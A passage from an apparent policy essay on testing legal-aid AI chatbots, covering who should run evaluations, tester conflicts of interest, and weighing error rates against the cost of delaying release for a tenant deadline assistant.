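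According to a preliminary report from Utah Courts (2026), the sandbox can't show whether AI is safe without a lawyer, because it approved no AI services that operate without one. Lawyers, their employees, or document software with a lawyer's involvement delivered 79% of the services, so the complaint rate is mostly evidence about help that involved a lawyer.

### Who should run the tests

A provider knows its own system and can afford to test it, but it profits from a good result. Guha and colleagues explain how a provider can influence the result without faking anything, for example by choosing easy tasks or reporting only a flattering average. Paxton AI advertised accuracy of over 94% on a Stanford benchmark, but even simple programs that ignore word order score almost perfectly on that task. After academics found that a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of their questions,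 the company said its own tests showed a 10% error rate. Different questions might explain the gap, but only the academics had made theirs available.

Other testers have different weaknesses. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but they compete with one another and have little reason to share what they learn. Academics can design rigorous tests, but journals usually expect them to publish the questions and give little credit for repeating an old test on new models. Regulators have a duty to the public but often lack technical staff.

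Guha and colleagues propose different testing arrangements for different budgets. If funding is ample, an independent institution could run regular private tests, as NIST does for face recognition. If there is less, a consortium of regulators, academics, law firms and developers could share the work. If there is very little, funders should pay for tests of services for people who can't afford a lawyer, because those people are least able to judge a tool for themselves.

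Their analysis mainly concerns products sold to lawyers, which academics often can't access. Access is a smaller obstacle for public chatbots because anyone can test ChatGPT, but marking the answers still costs money.

For the deadline assistant, the court could confirm the deadlines and supply real questions, a university could design the tests, and lawyers from another legal aid group could mark the answers. The group that built the assistant could pay for this work, as long as it can't choose the questions or block publication.

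Investments can also compromise a tester's independence. Sacra, an investment research company, reports that NextLadder Ventures invested in Vals AI, its partner on the Access to Justice Benchmark. A statement from NextLadder or Vals AI would be better evidence. Sacra also reports that Vals AI sells its services to AI developers and that its public benchmarks help attract those customers.

None of this proves bias, and a company trying to please its customers would be unlikely to fail all 23 systems. But NextLadder Ventures could profit if the benchmark becomes influential, even if it is a poor guide to safety. Vals AI should disclose any such investment beside the results, and someone with no stake in either organisation should check a sample of the marking.

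### The cost of waiting

Testing takes time, and people go without help in the meantime. Suppose 20,000 tenants a year would use the assistant, and it would help 1,000 of them meet a response deadline they would otherwise miss. If the group has run only 252 clean tests, the assistant might also mislead up to 240 tenants a year (1.2% of 20,000). Even at that upper bound, waiting a year for more tests would do more harm than releasing the assistant. But if the court's web page already works well and the assistant would help only 100 tenants, early release could do more harm than good.

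The error rate alone is therefore not enough to decide when to release a chatbot. Keith Porcaro, who led the Nevada audit, argues that courts should compare a chatbot with the other help they could offer, rather than treat the choice as "AI or nothing." Many tenants would use a general chatbot while they waited, so the group should also compare its assistant with one.

Sargeant argues that decisions about AI in the justice system can't reasonably wait, and recommends faster ways of testing and learning alongside conventional evaluation. Another recommendation is to offer public tools for sensitive problems as part of a service with human support. The legal aid group could combine these ideas by first offering the assistant at a courthouse help desk, where staff check every date before the tenant leaves. Each conversation would test the assistant on a real question, and staff would catch most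 errors before they did harm.

If 5,000 tenants a year came to the desk, it would take about seven months to collect the 3,000 conversations without a serious error needed to support the weaker claim of one in 1,000. The 30,000 needed for one in 10,000 would take six years, and the developer would almost certainly replace the model before then, so much of the earlier evidence would no longer apply. The group would have to rely on automated tests for the rarest errors, or accept a weaker claim if the alternatives are bad enough. A help desk that closes at five also couldn't help a tenant who finds a notice on her door on Friday evening.
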